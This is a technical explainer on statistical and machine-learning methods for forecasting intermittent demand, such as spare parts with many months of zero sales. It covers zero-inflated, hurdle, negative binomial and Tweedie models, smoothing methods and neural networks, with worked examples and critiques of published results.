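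Longer blocks can also help with products that are going out of use. Yearly totals may show a decline that isn't visible in monthly data, and Croston's method updates more often when fewer blocks are empty. Sanguri and colleagues object that an equal average gives every block length the same weight, whether or not it shows the decline. They instead estimate the weights from each product's history, which worked better for products at risk of obsolescence in their tests on simulated and real data.

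Aggregation makes sMAPE usable only if forecasts are also scored over the longer periods. Suppose customers order two units in one of the next five months and nothing in the other four. A forecast of 2.5 units for the whole five months has an sMAPE of 22%. The same forecast split into 0.5 units a month has an sMAPE of 184%, because each of the four months without orders scores the maximum of 200%.

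## How do probability distributions make room for extra zeros?

For a predictive distribution of demand in whole units, the usual first choice is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that customers buy independently, one unit at a time. If they buy λ units a month on average, the probabilities of no demand and of k units are

P(0) = e^−λ

P(k) = e^−λ λᵏ / k!

The mean, λ, determines the whole Poisson distribution. If a product averages half a unit a month, the distribution predicts no demand in e^−0.5, or 61%, of months, and a variance of 0.5. If the product has no demand in 80% of months, the distribution can match that only by lowering the mean to 0.22.

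### A second source of zeros

Lambert (1992), in *Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression, With an Application to Defects in Manufacturing*, found this limit in soldering data. An experiment at AT&T Bell Laboratories divided 25 circuit boards into 675 areas and counted the badly soldered leads in each. 81% of areas had no defects, but the best Poisson model, which allowed for the amount of solder and other conditions, predicted only 71%. The model also predicted that 3.7% of areas would have nine or more defects, when 5.2% did. Lambert attributed this to the process moving between a "perfect" state, in which defects were almost impossible, and an imperfect one, in which they were possible but not inevitable.

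The zero-inflated Poisson distribution puts this idea into a formula. With probability w the count is zero whatever else happens, and otherwise it follows a Poisson distribution:

P(0) = w + (1 − w)e^−λ

P(k) = (1 − w)e^−λ λᵏ / k!, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

For a spare part, the perfect state might be a month in which the customer's machine is idle. When the machine runs, it may or may not need a part. If w is 0.5 and λ is 1, the chance of a month with no demand is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.684, and mean demand is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. About 73% of the months with no demand come from idle machines and 27% from machines that ran and needed no parts.

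The sales record doesn't show which months are which, so Lambert estimates w and λ by repeating two steps:

1. Use the current values of w and λ to calculate the probability that each zero came from the perfect state, which is w / (w + (1 − w)e^−λ).
2. Set w to the average of these probabilities over all periods, counting 0 for periods with demand. Set λ to total demand divided by the expected number of periods in the ordinary state.

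For the pump seal, which had no orders in eight of twelve months, the estimates are w = 0.58 and λ = 1.59. These values reproduce both the seal's average demand of 0.67 and its two-thirds share of months without orders.

In the full method, w and λ can each depend on known conditions. Lambert found two sets of soldering conditions with about the same average number of defects, but the perfect state was more likely under one set, while the imperfect state produced fewer defects under the other. A model of the average alone would not have shown this difference.

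Separating the two kinds of zero takes a lot of data. Lambert simulated samples in which half the counts were zero. With 25 observations, the average estimates for the perfect state were wrong by a factor of 4,500. Leaving out the samples in which the calculation failed greatly reduced the error, and the estimates for the Poisson part were close to the true values throughout. Twenty-five observations is about two years of monthly sales, which is all the history many products have.

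### Hurdle models

A hurdle model has only one source of zeros. Demand occurs with probability p, and when it occurs its size is at least one unit, so the chance of a month with no demand is 1 − p. The running example is a hurdle distribution with p = 0.3 and sizes of 1, 2 or 3.

The size part needs a distribution that excludes zero. One option is to remove the zero from a Poisson distribution and scale up the other probabilities, and another is to add one to a Poisson count. The second gives the hurdle-shifted Poisson distribution:

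demand = occurrence × (1 + Z), where Z has a Poisson distribution

With p = 0.3 and an average Z of 1, the average order is two units, as in the running example. The probabilities of one, two, three and at least four units are then 0.11, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.02.

Zero-inflated and hurdle models explain zeros differently but can give identical forecasts. For example, the zero-inflated distribution above, with w = 0.5 and λ = 1, gives every level of demand the same probability as a hurdle model with p = 0.316 and sizes from a Poisson distribution with its zero removed. If a product's demand probabilities never change, sales data cannot show which explanation is true. The two models differ once conditions such as price affect the two parts of each model separately. A hurdle model can also describe a product with fewer zeros than a Poisson distribution would give, which a zero-inflated model cannot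 do.

The hurdle model is easier to fit because every zero belongs to the occurrence part and every order to the size part, so the forecaster can estimate the two parts separately. Most of the models for intermittent demand below use this structure, although many people call any model that treats zeros separately "zero-inflated".

### Many zeros without a second source

A product can also have many zeros because its demand is more variable than a Poisson distribution allows. The negative binomial distribution adds a size parameter r, which controls that variability. If mean demand is μ,

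P(0) = (r / (r + μ))^r

variance = μ + μ²/r

A small r means highly variable demand, and as r grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. This distribution can arise when the rate of buying varies from month to month, following a gamma distribution (a flexible distribution over positive numbers). *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items* (Snyder, Ord and Beaumont, 2010) describes another way it can arise, in which customers place orders at random times and for varying amounts, with larger orders progressively rarer.

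The table compares three distributions with the same mean of 0.5.

| Distribution | No demand | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 or more | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 61% | 30% | 8% | 1% | 3 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson (w = 0.5, λ = 1) | 68% | 18% | 9% | 4% | 3 |
| Negative binomial (r = 0.3) | 75% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 5 |

The negative binomial produces the most zeros, although it has no separate mechanism for adding them. It also produces the most large orders, so a company that mistakes negative binomial demand for another distribution may hold too little stock.

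In *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, a paper on airline routes with few bookings and none on most days, Gudavadze (2026) advises starting with the simplest count model and adding parts only when checks on the data show they are needed. The first step is to exclude days when nobody could have booked because the flight did not operate or the airline had closed the fare. Like stockouts, such days are not evidence of zero demand. The forecaster then fits a Poisson model and checks whether the counts vary more than it allows. If they do, the forecaster switches to a negative binomial distribution. A zero-inflated or hurdle model is worth trying only if zeros are still clearly more frequent than the fitted model predicts.

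A Poisson distribution with the pump seal's mean monthly demand of 0.67 predicts 6.2 empty months in a year, but the seal had 8. If customers had bought the eight seals one at a time in random months, only 5% of years would have had eight or more empty months. The variance of monthly demand, 1.06, is also well above the mean. Gudavadze's formula for the extra variability gives r = 1.14, and a negative binomial distribution with that value predicts 7.1 empty months. The remaining excess is less than one month, so the rule stops at the negative binomial.

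Gudavadze's own experiments use only simulated data from Poisson and negative binomial distributions, so they do not show how well the last step works. But the paper's model has another advantage for products with almost no history. It assumes that each route's booking rate comes from a gamma distribution shared by all routes, and it estimates that distribution from the whole network. The estimated rate for one route is

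(a + bookings) / (b + flights)

where a and b describe the network and a/b is its average rate. With a = 1.2 and b = 8, the average is 0.15 bookings per flight. A route with no bookings on 14 flights gets an estimate of 1.2/22 = 0.055, whereas its own record alone would give zero. Because the true rate remains uncertain, the forecast for the next flight is a negative binomial distribution rather than a Poisson.

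The negative binomial's main restriction is its shape. Damato and colleagues point out that it has a single peak, while intermittent demand often has one peak at zero and another at the usual order size. Suppose customers buy a part in one month out of ten, about six units at a time. A negative binomial with the right mean and the right share of zeros gives a 3.1% chance of an order for one unit and a 0.4% chance of an order for six. A hurdle-shifted Poisson gives 0.07% and 1.8% for the same orders. Because Poisson sizes vary little around their average, Damato and colleagues also use a hurdle-shifted negative binomial, in which Z follows a negative binomial distribution. This model has separate parameters for the probability of demand and for the spread of order sizes.

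### Updating the probabilities over time

All these distributions are static until something changes their parameters. Snyder and colleagues, whose article appeared in 2012 as *Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories*, attached exponential smoothing to them. In their hurdle-shifted Poisson model, the probability of demand follows

pₜ = (1 − φ − α)p̄ + φpₜ₋₁ + αoₜ₋₁

Here o is the occurrence, p̄ is a long-run probability, and φ and α are constants. A similar equation updates the average order size. The forecaster chooses the constants that make the observed demands most probable when each month is forecast from the months before it.

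If φ and α add up to 1, the long-run term disappears and the equation becomes the TSB method's probability update. Snyder and colleagues call this the undamped version. If they add up to less than 1, the damped version pulls the estimate back toward p̄. Suppose both versions start at a probability of 1/3 with α = 0.1, and the damped one has φ = 0.8. After twelve months without a sale, the undamped probability is 0.09 and the damped one is 0.18. If the product never sells again, the first falls toward zero, but the second levels off at about 0.17. A damped model therefore suits a product with a steady long-run level of demand, but not one that customers have stopped buying.

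Both versions use simulation to forecast several months ahead. The computer draws next month's demand from the distribution, updates the parameters as if that demand had happened, then draws the month after, and repeats the whole process 100,000 times. In the undamped version, each simulated zero makes further zeros more likely, and over long horizons the simulated series get stuck at zero. Snyder and colleagues still prefer this version because it has fewer constants to estimate and most business series have no fixed long-run level.

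### iETS and its occurrence models

Svetunkov and Boylan (2017), in *Multiplicative State-Space Models for Intermittent Time Series*, object that such equations describe how a forecaster revises an estimate, not how demand itself changes. That makes it hard to add a trend or the effect of a promotion. Researchers had long looked for a model of demand that would justify Croston's method. In 2005 Shenstone and Hyndman concluded that any such model would have to allow negative demand. Svetunkov and Boylan trace this conclusion to the assumption that random errors add to demand. In their own model, called iETS for intermittent exponential smoothing, the errors multiply demand instead:

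zₜ = lₜ₋₁(1 + εₜ)

lₜ = lₜ₋₁(1 + αεₜ)

Here z is the demand size, l is its underlying level and 1 + ε is a random factor that is always positive, so z is also positive. The level represents what customers would have bought. It can change even in months without demand, but the forecaster sees it only when an order arrives.

Observed demand is z multiplied by the occurrence, and iETS offers five models for the probability of occurrence. *oes()*, the software documentation (Svetunkov, 2026), defines them with two positive quantities, a and b, each of which can follow its own smoothing model.

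| Occurrence model | Probability of demand | What changes over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | p | Nothing |
| Odds ratio | a / (a + 1) | a, the odds in favor of demand |
| Inverse odds ratio | 1 / (1 + b) | b, the odds against demand |
| Direct | a, up to a limit of 1 | The probability itself |
| General | a / (a + b) | Both a and b |

In the running example, the odds against demand are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Adding 1 gives 3.33, the average interval between demands. Croston's method smooths that interval, which is why the inverse odds ratio model underlies it. The direct model underlies the TSB method.

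The choice matters when the frequency of demand is changing. In *iETS*, Svetunkov and Boylan recommend the inverse odds ratio model for a product whose sales are becoming regular, and use the direct model for one that is going out of use. Software can choose between them with an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit to past data and penalizes each additional parameter. If demand occurs in every period, iETS becomes ordinary exponential smoothing, so software can also use this score to decide whether a product needs an occurrence part. A company then doesn't need to sort its products first using cut-offs such as 1.32.

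Svetunkov gives an artificial example in which demand fades over 50 months. In the fitted model, the probability of demand is roughly 0.2 a month by the end of the next five months. The 95% quantile for total demand over those months is 1.21 units, which Svetunkov rounds up to a stock of two, but the mean forecast is 0.31 units. A probability of 0.2 or more in each month implies about one order, which must be for at least one unit. The mean is lower because the basic version of iETS treats order sizes as continuous, so they can fall below one unit. Svetunkov and Boylan also describe a version for whole units that rounds every simulated order up.

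### Willemain's bootstrap

These smoothing models change the probability of demand gradually. In *A new approach to forecasting intermittent demand for service parts inventories* (2004), Willemain and colleagues instead let this probability depend on whether the product sold in the previous month. They model demand occurrence as a two-state Markov chain, which moves between "no demand" and "demand" with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state.

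For the pump seal, four of the eight empty months were followed by a month with an order. The three months with orders before December were each followed by an empty month. The chain therefore gives a 50% chance of an order after an empty month and no chance after a month with an order. The last order came in December, so the forecast probabilities of an order for January to April are 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, and later ones settle toward the long-run average of 1/3. A static model would give 1/3 in every month.

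The zero for January depends on only three past cases. If the months were independent, all three orders would be followed by empty months about 30% of the time, so the pattern may be chance. With several years of data, the same counts could show whether customers stay away for a while after stocking up or whether orders come in clusters.

The order sizes come from a bootstrap, a method that reuses past observations instead of assuming a formula for them. To forecast the total over a lead time (the wait for new stock to arrive), the computer repeats these steps many times:

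1. Simulate which months will have demand, using the Markov chain.
2. For each month with demand, pick one of the past order sizes at random.
3. Add some random noise to that size and round it to a whole number, so that amounts missing from the record, such as four seals, can also occur.
4. Add up the months.

The simulated totals form the predictive distribution. A related method by Zhou and Viswanathan draws past intervals between orders instead of using a Markov chain. *On the performance of adjusted bootstrapping methods for intermittent demand forecasting* changes both methods so that demand always occurs in the first period of the simulated lead time. This change addresses the reordering problem that led Croston to his method.

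### The Tweedie distribution

Hurdle models specify the chance of an order and its size separately. The Tweedie distribution derives both from one process. The number of orders in a month follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and the size of each order follows a gamma distribution. Demand is the sum of the order sizes. It is zero only if no orders arrive, so the chance of a month with no demand is e^−λ.

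Forecasters usually describe the distribution by its mean μ, a dispersion φ and a power ρ between 1 and 2. Its variance is φμ^ρ, and

λ = μ^(2−ρ) / (φ(2 − ρ))

P(0) = e^−λ

The running example has a mean of 0.6 and a 70% chance of no demand, so λ must be 0.357 to match it. Setting ρ = 1.5 then requires φ = 4.34 and gives a variance of 2.02. Setting ρ = 1.2 requires φ = 2.33 and gives a variance of 1.26, closer to the true 1.04. Once the mean and the share of zeros are set, the power ρ therefore controls how widely order sizes vary.

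Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025), in *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*, were the first to use the complete Tweedie distribution for intermittent demand. They value its long upper tail and the second peak it generally has above zero. Whether that peak appears depends on the power ρ. In the example, it appears a little above one unit at ρ = 1.2, but at ρ = 1.5 the smallest orders are the most likely.

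The main difficulty is computing the formula for positive demands, which contains an infinite sum. Many machine-learning programs use a shortcut called the Tweedie loss, which drops that sum and fixes φ at 1. The programs that Damato and colleagues discuss use this loss to forecast the mean but give no predictive distribution.

Tweedie amounts are also continuous, so a forecaster with data in whole units has to round them. Rounding turns every amount below half a unit into a zero. This raises the chance of zero demand from 70% to 77% in the example with ρ = 1.5, but only to 71% with ρ = 1.2.

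### How TWEES keeps the mean and the zeros consistent

In a Tweedie distribution with fixed φ and ρ, the mean also determines the chance of zero. Suppose the average demand in the example doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. With ρ = 1.5 and φ = 4.34, the distribution implies that orders become 41% more frequent and 41% larger, so the chance of an empty month falls from 70% to 60%. If customers instead buy as often as before but twice as much each time, the true chance stays at 70% and the forecast is ten percentage points too low.

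TWEES, a model that Damato and colleagues introduced in *fable.intermittent*, removes this link by smoothing two series. One recursion updates the mean μ from each month's demand, and another updates the probability p from each month's occurrence. Both have the damped form that Snyder and colleagues used, with separate constants. The model then sets the dispersion to the one value that makes the Tweedie's chance of zero equal 1 − p:

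φ = μ^(2−ρ) / ((2 − ρ) × (−log(1 − p)))

In the example, with μ = 1.2 and p still at 0.3, the dispersion rises from 4.34 to 6.14 and the chance of a month with no orders stays at 70%. If orders become more frequent instead, p rises and the dispersion falls.

Unlike TSB, TWEES smooths total demand rather than order sizes, so it updates the mean every month even when orders are rare. The software estimates the power and all the smoothing constants together, keeping the power between 1.2 and 1.8 so that the calculation stays fast and stable. Damato and colleagues report that a version with a single recursion did worse in early trials.

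### When occurrence and size are related

Most models that separate occurrence from size keep Croston's assumption that the two are independent. Svetunkov and Boylan assume this in iETS and note that dropping it would lead to a different model. But Damato and colleagues (2025) point out that Willemain and others (1994) and Altay and others (2012) found correlations between intervals and order sizes.

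The assumption is harmless for a static forecast of a single month. A size exists only when there is demand, so the forecaster needs only the probability of demand and the distribution of past sizes. The assumption becomes a problem when the forecast covers several months or depends on how long ago the last order came.

Suppose a workshop uses exactly one filter a month. Each month it has a one-in-three chance of placing an order, which replaces all the filters used since the last one. Orders therefore average three filters and are larger after longer gaps. Over twelve months the workshop orders about twelve filters, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A model with the right probability of demand and the right distribution of order sizes, but which treats order size as independent of the gap before it, gives the same average and a standard deviation of 6.9. It allows several large orders in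 quick succession, which the workshop would never need. A supplier that used this model and set its safety stock in proportion to the standard deviation would hold twice as much as necessary.

If a promotion makes customers buy both more often and in larger amounts, large orders cluster together, and a model that treats frequency and size as unrelated will instead underestimate how high total demand can go.

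## How do machine-learning models predict occurrence and size?

A shop usually plans a promotion weeks ahead, but a method that uses only past sales cannot react until customers start buying more. A machine-learning model can also use the promotion calendar, prices, holidays and product categories, and learn how each affects the chance of a sale and its size.

A single slow-moving product has too few sales for a model to learn from. In one set of Royal Air Force records, the average spare part had demand in fewer than 9 of 84 months. A global model fits one set of parameters to all 5,000 parts in the set, which together had 42,695 months with demand. It forecasts each part from that part's own recent history, so parts with different histories get different forecasts. Damato and colleagues note that neural networks gave mixed results when trained on one series at a time and much better results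 when trained on many. A global model can also forecast the effect of a discount on a product that has never had one, if similar products have been discounted.

### Small networks and deep renewal processes

Early neural networks for intermittent demand had very few inputs. In 2008, Gutierrez and others trained one with three hidden units to predict the next period's demand from the size of the last order and the time since it arrived. In *Intermittent demand forecasts with neural networks*, Kourentzes (2013) used networks to forecast a demand rate that can change from period to period. The networks did poorly on MAE but well on measures of stock performance, and Kourentzes concluded that forecasters should pay more attention to stock performance. The poor MAE is weak evidence against the networks, since forecasting zero gives a low MAE for most such products.

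*Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Deep Renewal Processes* (Türkmen, Wang and Januschowski, 2019) rebuilt Croston's method around a neural network. A renewal process is a series of events whose waiting times all come from the same distribution. If demand is equally likely in every period, that distribution is geometric. Türkmen and colleagues also allow a negative binomial distribution, under which an order can become more or less likely as time passes since the last one. The table compares three distributions, each with an average interval of three months. It shows the chance of an order in each month after the last one, given that none has come since.

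| Distribution of intervals | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Negative binomial, fairly regular orders (r = 10) | 16% | 32% | 43% | 51% |
| Negative binomial, clustered orders (r = 0.5) | 45% | 32% | 29% | 27% |

A recurrent network, which updates a running summary as it reads a sequence, then takes the place of Croston's exponential smoothing:

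1. When an order arrives, the network reads its size and the interval before it, and updates a short list of numbers that summarizes the product's past orders.
2. Two formulas turn that list into an average for the next interval and an average for the next order size.
3. The computer draws an interval and a size from distributions with those averages, feeds them back into the network, and repeats until it has covered the forecast period.

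All products share the network's parameters. The model can learn that a long gap follows a large order, as when a customer stocks up. But it draws each order's size without using the interval just before it, so it cannot learn that a large order follows a long gap, as when a workshop replaces all the filters it has used since its last order.

Another limit appeared in a simulated test where every order was for ten units and the gaps alternated between 4 and 16 periods. A forecaster who spotted the pattern would make no errors, but the recurrent model had a root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) of 2.331, hardly better than the 2.339 of Croston's method. Part of the reason is that a negative binomial distribution cannot describe a fixed gap. When the average gap is 16 periods, the distribution's standard deviation is always more than 3.8 periods.

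*Forecasting intermittent and sparse time series* (Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues, 2021) extended the tests to five real datasets. The table gives results from the study's preprint, *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes*. The P90 loss is twice the quantile loss at the 90% level. The static model and the network in the table both use geometric intervals and Poisson sizes, so comparing their P90 columns isolates the effect of the network.

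| Dataset (series) | P90 loss, static | P90 loss, network | RMSE, Croston | RMSE, network | sMAPE, Croston | sMAPE, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Parts (2,503) | 0.638 | 0.447 | 1.372 | 1.062 | 160% | 176% |
| Auto (1,227) | 1.527 | 1.649 | 7.881 | 8.725 | 108% | 106% |
| RAF (5,000) | 2.878 | 2.592 | 16.545 | 16.625 | 195% | 195% |
| Online retailer (1,381) | 3.043 | 2.906 | 7.456 | 7.393 | 174% | 170% |
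| M5 (30,489) | 0.730 | 0.654 | 2.299 | 2.387 | 143% | 142% |

The network improved the P90 loss on every dataset except Auto, where it had only 18 months of history per product. But on the RAF parts, a static model with negative binomial order sizes scored 2.354, better than any of the networks. Croston's method had the lower RMSE on three of the five datasets. Averaged over all five, the recurrent models' P90 loss was about 5% below the static model's, with or without negative binomial intervals, so the gain came from the network rather than the more flexible intervals.

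On Car Parts, the recurrent models had the lowest RMSE but the worst sMAPE of all the fitted models. A forecast of zero scored an sMAPE of 200% on every dataset, so the study must have either left out periods when both the forecast and actual demand were zero or given them the maximum error.

The study reports no quantile loss for the zero forecast, which would be a useful comparison because quantile loss at the 50% level is the absolute error of the median forecast. On Car Parts, the network in the table scored 0.396 on this measure and the static model scored 0.750. *When Does Pooling Pay?* found that a constant forecast of zero had the best MASE on its version of the same data, so much of the network's improvement may come from lowering its median forecasts to zero.

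The 2019 paper left for future work a comparison with DeepAR, a recurrent network from Amazon that forecasts every period directly. The longer, later study includes neither DeepAR nor boosted trees among its baselines. The model's advantage over simple models also varies a lot between tests. On the online retailer's sales, the version with negative binomial intervals and sizes cut the P90 loss by 46% in the 2019 paper and by 4% in the later one. *When Does Pooling Pay?* reran the original code, and three configurations broke down during training and produced no forecasts.

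### One network, two outputs

Most later networks give a distribution for each period instead of jumping from order to order. The main part of the network turns a product's recent history into a list of numbers. For each parameter of the distribution, the last layer takes a weighted sum x of those numbers and converts it to the permitted range:

probability of demand: 1 / (1 + e^−x)

positive parameters, such as an average: log(1 + e^x)

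If the two sums are −0.85 and 0.54, the results are 0.30 and 1.0. In a hurdle-shifted Poisson distribution, the first result is the probability of demand, here 30%. The second is the mean of a Poisson count, to which the distribution adds one unit, so the average order is two units. Both values match the running example.

Damato and colleagues were the first to give networks a hurdle-shifted negative binomial output. Networks train better when all products have similar values, but scaling sales to achieve this produces fractions such as 0.4 units, and a count distribution covers only whole numbers. Damato and colleagues therefore divide the network's input sales history by the product's average order size, then scale the distribution's parameters back up before evaluating it on the actual sales.

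Training adjusts the network to make the observed demands as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of their probability. For a hurdle model, with g(y) for the probability that an order is for y units, the loss in one period is

−log(1 − p), if there is no demand

−log p − log g(y), if demand is y

The terms in p are binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. The term in g is an ordinary likelihood for order sizes, and it appears only in periods with demand. With the true probabilities of the running example, a month without demand adds −log 0.7 = 0.36 to the loss, and a month with an order for two units adds −log 0.3 − log(1/3) = 1.20 + 1.10 = 2.30. The network learns about order sizes from only the 30% of months with orders.

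The loss of a strictly zero-inflated model does not split this cleanly, because a month without demand adds −log(w + (1 − w)e^−λ), which involves both parts of the model.

When a single network predicts both occurrence and size, the two terms of the hurdle loss adjust the same inner layers, so improving one can worsen the other. Separating occurrence from size does not always help. *Accuracy Is Not Service* combined an estimate of occurrence with order sizes based on Chronos, a forecasting network that Amazon pretrained on many series. Over 4,558 materials, the combination had a worse MASE than Chronos alone (0.926 versus 0.834), and its forecasts fell further below actual demand.

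### The Tweedie loss in boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees are a common alternative to neural networks. They add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Many successful M5 entries used LightGBM, a popular library for building them. According to *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023), LightGBM includes Poisson and Tweedie losses for demand data but no negative binomial loss, so the paper supplies its own.

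For a demand y, a forecast μ and a power ρ between 1 and 2, the Tweedie loss is

−y μ^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ) + μ^(2−ρ) / (2 − ρ)

With ρ = 1.5, the Tweedie loss for demand y and forecast μ is 2y/√μ + 2√μ. The first term penalizes low forecasts when there is demand, and the second penalizes high forecasts in every period. The slope of the loss is (μ − y)/μ^ρ, which averages to zero when μ equals mean demand. The best forecast is therefore the same as under squared error, but the Tweedie loss gives less weight to errors on products with high sales.

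In the running example, the expected loss is 3.1 when the forecast is the mean of 0.6 and 12.2 when the forecast is 0.01, and the loss grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. A model trained this way will not forecast exactly zero for a product that sometimes sells, so its sMAPE is 200% in every period without demand.

The loss trains only the mean, so a forecast of 0.6 could mean frequent small orders or rare large ones. If the forecast were treated as a full Tweedie distribution, with the dispersion φ fixed at 1 as in the loss, the chance of a month without demand would be 21%, when the true figure is 70%. A full Tweedie likelihood also estimates the dispersion and gives a complete distribution. Damato and colleagues' 2025 model was less accurate when they trained it with the simplified formula instead of the full likelihood.

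*Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) used the Tweedie loss as the default for a neural network, but a search over the network's settings selected a hurdle negative binomial loss on the M5 data and on grocery sales from the retailer Favorita. The study kept the Tweedie loss for LightGBM on M5.

### Switch-Hurdle

Muşat and Căbuz (2026), in *Switch-Hurdle*, combined a hurdle output with a network that processes different kinds of sales days differently. They work at eMAG, a Romanian online retailer, and their model forecasts daily sales four weeks ahead:

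1. An encoder reads the last 56 days of sales, prices and events. Each of its two layers contains four small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each day to one of them.
2. For each future day, a decoder combines the previous day's forecast, planned prices and promotions, and the relevant parts of the encoder's output.
3. The hurdle output gives the probability of a sale, and the mean and spread of a negative binomial distribution with its zero removed.

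Choosing a single expert doesn't show whether another would have done better. During training, the model therefore forecasts with the chosen expert but adjusts the router as if the forecast had blended all four. A penalty makes the router less likely to assign every day to the same expert.

The router learned to separate kinds of demand. In the first layer, one expert received 67.5% of the days without sales, and another received 94% of the days with sales spikes. In the second layer, one of the four experts received almost nothing, despite the penalty.

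Muşat and Căbuz trained two versions of the model. The first minimizes the split hurdle loss plus the router penalty. The second adds MAE and reduces the weight on the other two terms, which starts at 1 and falls by 30% after each pass through the data until it reaches 0.05. After nine passes, MAE accounts for most of the training signal. Minimizing MAE pushes the forecast toward zero for a product that sells on fewer than half of all days.

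The tests used about 40,000 of eMAG's series, a 10% sample of those, and M5. The main competitors were DeepAR and two transformer networks, PatchTST and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT). WRMSSE, the main M5 measure, averages RMSSE over individual products and over totals such as whole stores, with more weight on higher sales values. The M5 columns report WRMSSE for the hurdle-loss version of the model and MASE for the MAE version.

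| Model | WMAPE, sample, hurdle loss | WMAPE, sample, MAE loss | WMAPE, all eMAG series | WRMSSE, M5 | MASE, M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 121% | 93% | 81% | 1.039 | 0.947 |
| DeepAR | 79% | 66% | 65% | 0.790 | 0.909 |
| TFT | 80% | 62% | 56% | 0.693 | 0.898 |
| Switch-Hurdle | 75% | 57% | 54% | 0.631 | 0.899 |

Switch-Hurdle has the lowest WMAPE and WRMSSE throughout, but TSMixer, another network, comes close on M5 with a WRMSSE of 0.640. TFT has a better MASE than Switch-Hurdle, very slightly on M5 and by 0.580 to 0.587 on the full eMAG data. A later comparison of design choices in the paper gives a different M5 MASE for Switch-Hurdle, 0.863, without explaining the difference. For individual M5 products, Switch-Hurdle, TFT and PatchTST have almost the same RMSE, so most of Switch-Hurdle's advantage in WRMSSE must come from the totals or the weighting.

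Changing the training loss affected WMAPE more than changing the model did. On the sample, Switch-Hurdle's WMAPE fell by 18 points when MAE replaced the hurdle loss as the main objective, while its lead over the next-best model was about 5 points under either loss. WMAPE ranks forecasts the same way MAE does, so a model trained on MAE has an advantage on WMAPE even if its probabilities are no better.

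Muşat and Căbuz say they trained the competing networks with the same two objectives. The results are therefore better evidence about the encoder and decoder than about separating occurrence from size. They also test changes to the experts and the router, but never replace the hurdle output with an ordinary one.

The paper also lacks full comparisons with two simpler methods. It tests Croston's method only on the eMAG sample, where the method's WMAPE of 93% is slightly better than the 100% that a constant forecast of zero would score. It does not test LightGBM at all, although it says that transformers often do worse than LightGBM on WRMSSE. The paper's claim to the best available results on M5 therefore lacks the most relevant comparison.

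### Parts with no sales history

All these models need some past sales, which a newly launched part does not have. Nathan, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *A two stage statistical framework for cold start spare part demand forecasting*, built a two-part model for such parts from sales records of 1,696 car parts. It has three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability of demand from the part's price, category and age, the month, and vehicle sales.
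2. A second model, trained only on months with demand, uses the same information to estimate the average order size.
3. The computer simulates 10,000 outcomes. Each is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise a draw from a gamma distribution with the estimated average.

Both models use CatBoost, another library for boosted trees. Nathan and colleagues call the result a zero-inflated gamma Monte Carlo model, but it is strictly a hurdle model because a gamma distribution never produces a zero. They divided the parts into five groups and forecast each group with a model trained on the other four, so no part's own sales influenced its forecasts.

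| Model | MAE | RMSE | MAPE, zero months dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (a linear model) | 6.04 | 12.45 | 96% |
| CatBoost, one model for all months | 6.04 | 12.47 | 99% |
| Tweedie regression | 6.26 | 13.16 | 82% |
| Simpler two-part model | 5.73 | 12.54 | 63% |
| Zero-inflated gamma model | 5.65 | 12.48 | 61% |
| DeepAR | 21.46 | 31.27 | 435% |

Separating occurrence from size reduced the MAE by about 6% compared with a single CatBoost model, but did not reduce the RMSE. The gain over the simpler two-part model was only 0.08 units. A likely source is the use of CatBoost instead of logistic regression to predict occurrence. The gamma distribution cannot explain the gain, because the point forecast is the average of the simulations, which is p times the average order size whatever distribution the sizes follow.

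Nathan and colleagues attribute the single model's high MAPE to positive forecasts in months without demand, but their MAPE excludes those months, so this cannot be the reason. The paper's MAE, WMAPE and average forecast also cannot all be correct. An MAE of 5.65 and a WMAPE of 34% imply an average demand of 16.6 units, but the reported average forecast is 5.65 units. Forecasts that averaged 11 units below demand would have an MAE of at least 11.

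The paper scores the whole predictive distribution with a continuous version of the ranked probability score, which was 3.27 for the gamma model and 15.41 for DeepAR. In a stock simulation with a 95% service target, the gamma model met 95% of demand and DeepAR met 86%, with similar average stock. DeepAR is a weak baseline here because it relies on past sales, and these parts had none. The paper reports neither result for the simpler two-part model, which came closest to the gamma model on MAE.

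## How is a probability of zero turned into a forecast of zero?

The two-part model for new car parts simulates 10,000 outcomes for each month, many of them exactly zero, and reports their average, which is always positive. A forecaster who wants an exact zero has to change that last step. The simplest change is to round the average to the nearest whole number. Another is to report the median instead. The forecaster can also set a cut-off for the probability of demand, then forecast zero when the probability is below it and a typical order size otherwise.

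The table applies these rules to four products with known probabilities. The last column uses the cut-off that gives the lowest expected sMAPE under convention (a), which counts a period as perfect when forecast and actual demand are both zero. That cut-off is 0.5 if all orders are the same size and higher if sizes vary.

| Probability of demand | Order sizes, equally likely | Mean | Rounded mean | Median | Cut-off rule |
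|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Always 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1, 10, 100 | 24.8 | 25 | 1 | 0 |

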